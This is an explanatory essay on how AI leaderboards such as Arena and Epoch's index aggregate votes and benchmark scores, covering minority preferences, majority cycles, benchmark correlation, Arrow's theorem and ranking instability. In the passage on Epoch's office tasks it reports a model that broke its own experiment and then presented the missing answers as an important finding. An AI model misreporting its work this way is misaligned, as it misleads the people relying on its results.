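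The mathematical guarantee is weak. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the version with doubling lists exceeds the 1/*k* limit by at most a constant factor, but that factor is at least 64. A limit of 64/*k* is more than 100% of users for any list shorter than 64, so the proof sets no useful limit for a top ten. The practical case for the method depends on simulations.

The method also can't run on Arena's existing votes, because it chooses each user's comparisons as it goes and needs more of them when there are more models to rank. Arena's early users cast fewer than three votes each on average. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore created artificial users from Arena's public data. They took the top 20 models, ranked them separately for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and gave each user a random variation on one category's ranking.

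When the artificial users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five were unstable. For the top five, this means that more than a fifth of the users preferred one absent model to all five on the list. With moderate variation, only the top five was unstable, and with a lot of variation, every list was stable. Both versions of the new method produced stable lists at every length.

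This result assumes that each user sticks to one category. A real person may ask for a recipe and later for help with a spreadsheet, and so has no fixed order of models. If users do specialize, Arena's categories differ enough that a single ranking would fail to represent a sizeable minority of them, but we can't tell from the simulation how many users specialize.

### Do majorities go round in circles?

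Voters can also disagree in a way that no single ranking can represent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A-B-C, a third B-C-A and a third C-A-B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, a pattern called a majority cycle. Whichever model a leaderboard puts first, two thirds of voters prefer another model to it. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out, no set of scores can reproduce such a pattern. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these votes would give all three models the same score and predict an even chance in every battle.

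*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when voters order the options at random, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. By contrast, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several voting rules to 33,000 early Arena conversations with 20 models and got mostly the same order as the site's ratings. It did find a cycle among three weak open models. But GPT-4 was the clear winner in the same dataset, beating every other selected model by majority, according to *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026).

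Even the cycles that do appear may be due to chance. *Game Arena* (2026), which ranks models by having them play games against each other, found no cycles in its full data but about two per sample when it drew samples of only 1,000 games. With few games per pair, chance reverses the results of some close matchups, and one reversal is often enough to create a cycle.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) used 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models to measure how much of the variation in head-to-head results is circular, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of scores could produce this kind of variation. Its share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% from luck alone in simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. An excess that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but it is small, and no single trio of models stood out. The evidence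 was weaker when Xing counted ties as half wins, since chance would produce a result that strong 6% of the time.

Such departures can occur without a majority cycle. If A wins 60% against B, B wins 60% against C, and A wins only 55% against C, no scores can fit all three results, because the first two would require A to win 69% against C. Yet all three majorities are consistent with the order A, B, C. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report that statistical models that allow circular win rates predict unseen Arena votes almost no better than ones that don't.

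Cycles are much more common when the votes come from metrics instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length as votes on models, three metrics at a time, and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a well-known exam for language models. Arena's users seem to agree far more than these metrics do. This doesn't remove the difficulty with minorities, because the polarized population has no majority cycle either.

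### Separate rankings for separate needs

Another response is to use more than one ranking. Arena ranks models separately for some kinds of prompt. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) finds that the order differs substantially between prompt categories in Arena's data, and offers a tool that lets users weight the categories. The French government runs its own voting site for a different group of users. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site had collected 250,000 votes by February 2026 and that about 89% of its data was in French.

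Narrow categories often get too few votes for a stable ranking. Requests about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, which would mean collecting around a million votes in total. They instead train a language model that takes a prompt and produces a Bradley-Terry score for every AI model on that prompt. It can rank models for a new request by drawing on votes for similar ones. Averaging the scores over someone's past prompts gives a personal ranking.

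Researchers trained prompt-specific ranking systems on up to 1.5 million Arena votes and tested them on 41,507 others. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than giving every outcome the same probability. The best prompt-specific system improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. Much of what looks like random disagreement between voters is therefore predictable from their prompts.

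Frick and colleagues also used the system to send each prompt to the model it rated best for that prompt. Over nine days on Arena in January 2025, this router scored 25 points above the best single model, enough to win about 54% of votes against it. The gap shows roughly how much better Arena's users could have done at the time with a model chosen for each prompt instead of the one ranked best on average. A better predictor might have widened the gap, which doesn't account for differences between people who type the same prompt.

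#### How much groups of people differ

Comparing the preferences of different groups requires knowing who is voting. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, a ranking by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recruited by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topics and sent at least three messages, and each message went to both models. The overall ranking weights the groups to match census figures.

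A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If the group rankings were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average difference among 28 models would be about 9. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. When scores are close, small differences can change ranks, so these shifts probably overstate how much preferences differ. There was little dispute at the very top. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best, and came first on each of the five qualities participants judged.

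Rankings also appear to depend on language, although the most dramatic figures need caution. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) ranked 52 models separately by language and task. Grok 4, one of the top five overall, came last on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. They also found that five rankings together "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote is covered if at least one ranking in the set gives the actual winner a comfortable chance of winning.

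Moondra and colleagues' groups could be as small as 50 votes, however. With 52 models, that gives each model about two battles, too few to distinguish a language community's preferences from chance. Using several rankings also makes it easy to cover votes. One ranking with wide gaps between models and another in the reverse order would together cover nearly every vote, even if voters had chosen at random. The researchers also tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them, which makes small groups look more consistent than they are.

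Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared each user's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 when the rankings used Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking misrepresents most users.

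But the average user had entered only 59 queries, so each model had about six battles per user. By the rough rule for margins of error, a score from six battles is uncertain by about 280 points either way. With so little data, users with identical tastes would get very different personal rankings. The same votes produced both 0.04 and 0.43, which suggests that the method of calculation also matters a great deal. Still, Gârbacea and colleagues found that users' topics and writing style helped predict their personal scores, so some of the variation is probably real.

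#### Keeping a common ranking and the exceptions

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that estimates one consensus ranking, how closely each judge follows it, and where each judge consistently departs from it. In its example, a programming expert and two general judges compare three pieces of code. One is correct but terse, one is polished but contains a fatal bug, and one is incomplete. The expert has a 62% probability of preferring the correct code to the polished code, while each general judge has a 15% probability. Pooling the three judges gives the correct code only 31% of the votes, and collecting more votes makes the wrong answer look more certain.

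Their method would report both the consensus for the polished code and the expert's dissent. It requires a record of which judge cast each vote, and it doesn't show whose judgment to trust. Separate rankings make sense when people disagree over tone, because that is a difference in taste. In this case, though, the general judges missed a bug, so a ranking tailored to their preferences would favor code that fails.

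### When the average is good enough

Defenders of a single ranking can reply that someone who knows nothing about a user has to go by the average. By the Borda result, if the voters resemble the users, the top-ranked model is the one whose answers a randomly chosen user is most likely to prefer to those of a randomly chosen rival. That is a reasonable goal for a default model in a general-purpose app. The evidence suggests that users usually lose little in such a setting when the model is chosen by the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on every quality in HUMAINE, and even using a router to choose a model for each prompt gained only 25 points.

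The reply depends on who votes. If a site's voters are mainly young, its average will favour models such as Magistral Medium and be a poor guide for a company serving pensioners. The reply also assumes that a bad match does about the same harm to everyone. In the polarized population, 60% of users rank A first and 40% rank it last, while everyone ranks C third or fourth. A school that has to pick one model for every pupil might prefer C if a pupil's last choice would be useless to that pupil, but the school can't learn from the votes whether it would be.

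Most people who choose a model know more about its users than this. They usually know the users' language and kind of work, and they can learn more from a user's first prompt. An app can also offer several models, and then taking the top few from an average ranking is the wrong way to choose them. Offering A and F would give every polarized user a favourite, while offering A, B and C would leave 40% without one.

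## Whether different measures of quality agree

Someone who knows exactly who will use a model, and for what, still has to choose a measure of quality. The options include votes, exams, programming tests and graded samples of office work. The simplest argument for using only one is that they all rank the models in the same order, so the choice makes no difference. If model A beats model B on every good measure, A also beats B on any weighted average of them, as long as no weight is negative, so nobody has to decide how much accuracy matters compared with tone.

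The argument is valid, so the remaining question is whether the measures agree. Researchers have tested this by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and measuring how strongly the scores correlate.

### One component behind many tests

If models that are good at maths are usually good at programming, a chart of their maths scores against their programming scores will show points close to a rising line. A model's position along that line is its score on the first component, and its distance to one side of the line is its score on the second. With more tests, the chart has more dimensions, but the calculation is the same. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models, and the second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation. The share of variance that the first component explains indicates how much of the difference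 between models a single number can reproduce.

That share depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component explains

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variance. Twelve unrelated tests would give 1/12, or about 8%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, using the 96 model configurations that had taken all twelve by July 2026. (A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting.) The average correlation was 0.79, for which the formula gives 81%. The actual figure was 79.4%. Four of the tests imitate paid work, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

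Other analyses also find a dominant component. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five tests.

Researchers disagree more about how many further components are real. A common check is to generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, then keep only the components larger than chance would produce. Zhu kept one component by this rule. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied it to a different leaderboard and kept five. Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used a looser rule on 44 tests and kept eight.

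### Epoch's index and the "Claudiness" component

The research group Epoch AI has built an index on the assumption that one dimension is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and predicts the model's score on the test as

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

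This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a test in place of the opponent and an added slope for how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Because many models have taken several tests, Epoch can put all the tests on one scale and compare models that have no test in common. By June 2026, the Epoch AI Capabilities Index combined 41 benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from around the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, examines what the index leaves out. The first component explained about half the variance, less than in the smaller sets of tests, and gave its main tests positive weights of similar size. A second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they did well at operating computers and at office tasks but badly at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. Epoch named this component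 "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest came from OpenAI.

The same contrast appeared again a year later, so the borderline component in the earlier dataset may not have been an accident. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

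Epoch AI also compared 15 benchmarks two at a time. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks on the same subject and 0.68 between benchmarks on different subjects. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.79 put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time. The share is about 75% at a correlation of 0.68, and 50% for unrelated benchmarks.

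Arena's ranking can agree with benchmarks even more closely. In 2024 Ni, Xue and colleagues built a test called *MixEval* by matching benchmark questions to queries that people had typed on the web. They reported a correlation of 0.96 between its ranking of models and Arena's, which means the two rankings put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. Caoui also found that perceived quality tracks benchmark performance. The main exception is factual accuracy, which correlated only weakly with preference in Arena's own audit.

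### Why the leaders can disagree when the correlation is high

A correlation of 0.96 is high, but it covers a whole population of models, including old and very small ones. The measures may agree less closely on the models people usually choose between, which are a few of the newest and strongest.

Suppose two tests each measure general ability plus something that only that test picks up. Across all models, ability has a standard deviation of 97 points and the test-specific part one of 22. The correlation between the tests is then

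97² / (97² + 22²) = 0.95

and they agree on the order of about 90% of pairs. Now keep only the leading models, whose ability varies with a standard deviation of just 10 points. The test-specific part varies as much as before, so the correlation drops to 10² / (10² + 22²), or 0.17, and the tests agree on only 55% of pairs. The tests haven't changed, but among the leaders there is too little difference in ability to outweigh what is peculiar to each test. Scores on Arena's text board are similarly bunched at the top.

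Time has a similar effect. Epoch points out that including both old and new models raises every correlation, because models released years apart differ on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, that factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to estimate this change precisely, and the uncertainty ranged from a slight rise to a drop of 33 points. A single factor still stood out after the adjustment, so progress over time cannot fully explain it.

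### The leaders on different boards

Four rankings from September 2026 show this in practice. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Improvado, a marketing software company, compared the two models' places on several leaderboards, including Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks that require tools.

| Ranking, September 2026 | Leader | Lead |
|---|---|---|
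| Arena text board, to 6 September | Claude Fable 5 | 2 points, within the margin of error |
| Agent Arena | Claude Fable 5.1 | Within the margin of error |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Tied at 53 |
| Epoch index | GPT-6 Astra | 2 points over Fable 5.1 |

Three different models led or tied for the lead across the four rankings, but none of the leads was large. Even Epoch's estimate for a published model can change by two points in a few weeks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, still behind GPT-6 Astra. These results fit the view that the leading models were about equally good and that their order depended on the ranking used.

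By late November both companies had released successors, and the rankings disagreed more. Gemini 4 Carbon came first on Arena's text board and Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65, but only at its maximum reasoning setting. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it tied with its rivals at 62 at a lower setting. On Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 tied with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

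#### Work graded by hand

Epoch also tested the two models on tasks from its own office, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and graded the results against the standard it sets for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on the grading list. Only 100% would justify handing the task to a model, because a person has to find and fix whatever falls short.

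In that October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. Tests with fixed answers seldom catch some of the kinds of failure that occurred. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a gap between the successors. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

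Seventeen points is a big difference between two models that have nearly indistinguishable scores on an index of some 40 benchmarks. But it rests on few tasks. The October round had 11. If November's was about as small, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 15 points. Chance alone would then be unlikely to explain the lead, but its size would be very uncertain. The graders also all work for one organisation, and people elsewhere may have a different idea of what makes a good chart or research plan.

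Another test of professional work gives the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology, but call it bad at software engineering. Its biggest gain was in what they call alignment, where it scored 37.6% against 9.3% for Fable 5.2, partly because it asked permission before acting and kept personal data private. If the 11 fields count equally, alignment alone adds 2.6 points to its overall lead over Fable 5.2.

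The ranking of two models from the same company can also depend on the type of measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 beats Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 on most published tests, but that Opus 5.5 does better on two where a judge rates a finished piece of work. Opus 5.5 also ranked higher on Arena's text board in November. Overall judgments of an answer may therefore share something that tests with fixed answers don't measure, though two models are weak evidence.

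### The reply from general capability

A defender of a single general capability factor can accept all these results and still think that one number is nearly enough. Part of the disagreement between tests is measurement error. Any test with a limited number of questions would give somewhat different scores with new questions, and this lowers its correlation with every other test. If two tests each correlate at 0.85 with a fresh version of themselves, their expected correlation with each other is at most 0.85, even if they measure the same ability. With that ceiling, correcting for measurement error raises Epoch's correlation between subjects from 0.68 to 0.80 (0.68 divided by 0.85). An index built from dozens of tests averages out much of this error, which is a reason to trust it over any single test that disagrees.

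The defender of a single metric can add that one number predicts well. Zhu held back each of the four work tests in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors raised this to 81% with the best-fitting method but did worse than the average with some other methods. Models have also improved on tests without fixed answers. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that a model completes well enough for a paying client, as judged by people. The best share was 2.5% when the index began, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

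Top models that swap ranks between measures usually score similarly on all of them, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Someone who picks the third-best model on a general index still gets a far better model than last year's.

These are good reasons to use a general index for coarse choices, such as between a current leading model and a small one. The last reply is weaker for choices among the leaders, because models that nearly tie on an index may still differ on the job. If even half of the 17-point gap in Epoch's office is real, an employer doing similar work would want to know about it. Averaging more tests doesn't help either, because it removes real differences in what models are good at along with random error.

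How widely the factor applies also depends on why it exists, and Epoch's post describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents and programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

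In the deep world, a high index would suggest that a model does well even on tasks nobody has tested, whereas in the contingent world it would suggest this only for the kinds of task that developers work on. Resistance to flattery or care with minor facts could then lag while the index rose, and a factor analysis would miss this unless it included tests of those qualities. Some newer models lost accuracy in Arena's factuality audit, which suggests that this can happen.

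### When no model is best at everything

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five qualities in the HUMAINE survey, so it would have ranked first however those qualities were weighted. Usually, though, each leading model is ahead on at least one quality, so ranking them requires a judgment about how much each quality matters.

Suppose model X scores 70 on preference and 60 on accuracy, while model Y scores 60 and 75. If preference has weight *w* and accuracy the rest, X comes first when

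70*w* + 60(1 − *w*) > 60*w* + 75(1 − *w*)

This simplifies to 10*w* > 15(1 − *w*), so X leads only if *w* is greater than 0.6. More votes or accuracy tests would make the four scores more precise, but would not determine whether *w* should be 0.5 or 0.7. That depends on how much accuracy someone is willing to give up for answers people like better.

Which model leads under equal weights depends on the units used for preference and accuracy. With the original scores, Y leads by 67.5 to 65. Suppose that models typically differ by 5 points on preference and by 15 on accuracy, and an analyst divides each score by that typical difference to make the two comparable. X is then 2 units ahead on preference and 1 unit behind on accuracy, so X leads under equal weights. In the new units, X leads whenever preference gets more than a third of the weight. Some buyers would reject both averages. A pharmacist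 who won't use a model that scores below 70 on accuracy has to choose Y, even if people strongly prefer X.

The first component's weights don't settle the question, because they reflect which tests vary together. If a testing company added ten programming tests to its set, the first component would shift towards programming, though nobody's needs had changed. A test unrelated to all the others would get almost no weight, even if it covered the one thing a buyer needed.

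Changing the tests can matter as much as changing the weights. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison, found that many articles reported that Fable 5.1 led 66 to 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, but that result came from an old version of the index. On the current version, both models scored 53, although neither had changed.

In *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* (2020), Ethayarajh and Jurafsky made a broader version of this argument. They borrowed the idea of utility from economics, where it means the benefit a particular consumer gets from a good, and applied it to both leaderboards and the people who use models. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy ignores what a model costs to run, which users have to pay. It also rewards an improvement only when the model moves up a place, whereas users benefit from a small improvement even if the ranking stays the same.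 They therefore wanted leaderboards to publish each model's size, energy use and speed, so that people could estimate what it was worth to them.

Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 65. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in the run that produced this score. A law firm that leaves a model to search documents overnight may find that worth the time and money. The same setting would be useless to a shop that answers customers by live chat, and a model much lower on the index would serve it better.

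## Why a ranking changes when models are added or removed

The set of models compared in a preference ranking changes often. According to Arena's changelog, 13 models were added to the text leaderboard in September 2026 alone, and Arena also retires old models. These additions and removals can affect the ranking of unchanged models in four ways.

| Cause | Effect on an unchanged model | Can two unchanged models swap order? |
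|---|---|---|
| A better model arrives | It drops one place | No |
| The zero point of the scale moves | Its score rises or falls along with all the others | No |
| The opponents change | Its score moves relative to some other models | Yes |
| The votes and prompts change | Its score moves relative to some other models | Yes |

The arrival of better models, which moved Claude Fable 5 from first place to sixth, is the easiest cause to interpret. The other three are harder to spot because the leaderboard looks the same as if the models themselves had improved or declined.

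### A scale without a fixed zero

A site has to choose the zero point of its Bradley-Terry scale. Suppose it keeps the average at 1500 and lists two models, at 1525 and 1475. It then adds a third model that is 125 points better than the stronger one. On the existing scale the new model would have 1650 points, which would raise the average to 1550, so the site subtracts 50 points from every score. The new model gets 1600, and the older models drop to 1475 and 1425. They are still 50 points apart, and the stronger one still wins 57% of their battles, but a reader comparing the new scores with the old ones could think both models had got worse.

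Anchoring prevents this by giving one or more established models a fixed score and measuring the others relative to it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that Arena fixed the score of Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an early open model, at 1,114 points. In their own analysis, they set it to zero instead, which shifts every score by the same amount and does not change the ranking.

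Agent Arena had no such anchor until November 2026. It assigns a model to each session at random and records signs of how well the work went, such as whether the user approved the result, rather than asking users to choose between two answers. A model's score on each sign was its average outcome minus the field average, with every model counted equally. If three models complete 60%, 50% and 40% of their tasks, the field average is 50% and their scores are +10, 0 and −10. If a fourth model that completes 70% joins them, the average rises to 55% and the first three models' scores fall to +5, −5 and −15. On 13 August, Arena (2026) credited Claude Opus 5 with a "net improvement" of 12.19% in a field of 49 models. Adding strong models would have lowered that figure even if Opus 5 had performed exactly as before.

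According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), Arena tied these scores to a set of established models on 18 November, so a score no longer drops just because the field has improved. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November accordingly gives the scores of 69 models in points, with Claude Fable 5.2 first at 1,487. Using several reference models also makes the scale less dependent on the quirks of any one of them. The 18 November update also introduced new indexes and dropped one of the signs, so the reference models are not the only reason the tables before and after it differ.

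Agent Arena averages each model's sessions separately, so adding a model shifts all the other models' unanchored scores on a given sign by the same amount and can't reorder them. Those scores fall if the new model does better than the field average and rise if it does worse. On the text board, every score depends on battles against other models, so a third model can change the gap between two others. Anchoring removes a shift that all models share, but it can't undo a change in that gap.

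### How a third model reverses the order of two others

Suppose that voters rank three models as follows, and always vote accordingly.

| Share of voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | A | B | C |
| 10% | A | C | B |
| 15% | B | A | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | A | B |

A beats B with 55% of the votes (35 + 10 + 10). If a site compares only these two, A leads by about 35 points (174 × ln(55/45)). Now the site adds C. A beats C with 60% of the votes (35 + 10 + 15), and B beats C with 80% (35 + 15 + 30). Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so A still wins 55% of the battles between them.

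With 100 votes on each pair, A has 55 + 60 = 115 wins and B has 45 + 80 = 125. The Bradley-Terry fit has to match these totals, so it puts B first. Under the fitted scores, B is expected to win 53.5 of its 100 votes against A and 71.5 against C, for a total of 125. A is expected to win 46.5 against B and 68.5 against C, for a total of 115. B now leads A by about 24 points, although no vote between A and B has changed.

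The direct votes put A 35 points ahead of B. But B's 80% win rate against C corresponds to a 241-point lead over C, and A's 60% win rate to a 70-point lead, so the battles against C put B about 170 points ahead of A. No pair of scores for A and B can fit both results, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

If votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, one set of scores would fit all the results. If A wins 55% against B and B wins 80% against C, A should win 83% against C. Had A done so, adding C would have left A 35 points ahead of B. A reversal therefore requires results that no single set of scores can fit. Xing's measurements suggest that departures from the model are small on Arena, but the leaders are so close together that a small departure may be enough to reverse their order.

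The number of votes on each pair matters too. A and B face the same opponents equally often, so whichever has more wins ranks higher. If each of the pairs with C gets *w* times as many votes as the pair A and B, then B leads when

45 + 80*w* > 55 + 60*w*

which means when *w* is greater than one half. With 100 votes between A and B, A stays ahead if each has 40 battles against C, and B overtakes it if each has 60. Arena's weighting makes all pairs count about equally, which would put B first. That is a sensible convention, but the votes themselves don't require it.

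Collecting more votes would not remove the reversal. Even with a million votes on every pair and tiny margins of error, B would still lead with C on the board and trail without it. The rank spread that Arena publishes accounts for chance in the votes within a given comparison set, but not for the choice of that set.

Both orders are defensible. A majority prefers A to each of the other models, so a company choosing between A and B for these voters has good reason to choose A, which 55% of them prefer to B. But B has the better average rank, which the Borda count rewards, and only 20% of voters rank it last, compared with 30% for A.

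### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty has no perfect cure. His theorem is about rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one common ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, state it for collections of tests, with each test in the role of a voter. No rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

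- Universality: the rule produces a ranking whatever orders the voters have.
- Pareto efficiency: if every voter puts A above B, the common ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's order always decides the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the common order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.

Independence fails in the example because adding C changed the common order of A and B, even though no voter changed their own order of the two. Ranking models by their average share of votes satisfies the other three conditions. Bradley-Terry scores give this ranking when all pairs are compared equally often.

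A site could give up a different condition. Listing models alphabetically satisfies independence, but it ignores the voters even when they all agree. Copying one voter's order also satisfies it, but ignores everyone else. Majority rule compares each pair separately, so C could not affect the order of A and B, and in the example it gives A, B, C. With other voters, though, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no ranking. *Arrow, Hausdorff, and Ambiguities* points out that a cleverer method won't help, because no method can satisfy all the conditions at once.

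*Arrow, Hausdorff, and Ambiguities in the Choice of Preferred States* (2019) also notes that the problem arises only when there are at least three options, since a simple majority can always settle a choice between two.

Majority rule is more attractive where circles are rare, as they seem to be among Arena's users. *Beyond Arrow* looks for settings in which majorities give a consistent order for benchmarks too.

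Zhang and Hardt illustrate the failure of independence with nine tests. Two models tie with 10 wins each. After a fourth model joins, one of them has 19 wins and the other 16, although no test has changed its order of the original three. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for the second figure, but the orders they list give 16.)

By the theorem, a rule will fail for some possible set of voters, but not necessarily often. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how sensitive existing benchmarks are to adding irrelevant models. Some benchmarks, such as HELM, combine tests by how often one model outranks another. They first ranked only the top fifth of HELM's models on accuracy, then added weaker ones, and the order of the top models changed considerably. They looked for the largest change that irrelevant additions can cause, so their results don't show how much rankings usually change.

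They also found that benchmarks are more sensitive when their tests disagree more, across 11 benchmarks that combine ranks and 7 that average scores. One test copied many times would give a perfectly stable ranking, but no more information than the single test. Likewise, if all voters ranked the models in the same order, adding C could never change that order. The instability comes from disagreement among voters, which is also what makes it worthwhile to ask many people.

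Adding a model doesn't change the other models' average test scores, because each model is scored independently. But errors in one test's answer key can change the ranking by average score. Suppose X beats Y by 10 points on one test and loses by 8 on another, so X has the higher average. Replacing half of the first test's answer key with random answers shrinks the 10-point gap to about 5, which gives Y the higher average even though each test still ranks the two models as before.

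### How far real rankings move

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all versions of Claude, and compared the order of the remaining models with and without that family. The largest shift in a model's rank was between one and four places, depending on the model. The Claude family had the widest influence, probably because its strongest member had taken part in 14,000 battles, more than any other model.

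Removing a family of models also removes votes, which alone could reorder models with close scores. Fleisig and colleagues therefore compared it with removing the same number of battles at random. Random removal explained part of the movement, but the presence of the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families raised some models further than random removal could. In a similar test with single models, 38% of the models gained more from another model's inclusion or removal than from random removals. Some of these cases may still be due to chance, because the researchers looked for the most influential model each time and ran only five random trials for comparison.

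Deliberate additions can have larger effects. When Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of a third model to the data, one model rose from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places. Models just below a cluster of close scores were the easiest to move, because a few extra points took them past several others.

As a remedy, the researchers tried giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. A win by the first-placed model counts in full, one by the second counts half, and one by the tenth counts a tenth. This cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8. The ranking as a whole did not become more stable, though, since the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

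In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) removed the most influential model from a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Removing that model, which had taken part in 6.2% of the battles, changed the rank of 28 others, one of them by 10 places. These changes combine the effect of lost votes with the effect of changed opponents. The same thing happened in a set of professional basketball results, where removing one team with 0.5% of the games moved 27 others by up to 13 places.

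#### A handful of votes

Changing a few individual votes can change which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of Arena's votes, or about two in a set of around 50,000, could do this. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to remove five votes from their set, or reverse three, to change the top model.

These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes. Random changes of the same size hardly affected the ranking. The margin of error also already showed that a lead of a point or two was insecure. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to be clear of the margins of error, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. Changing the opponents is more troubling because it can reverse a lead far outside the margin of error, as the A-B-C example shows.

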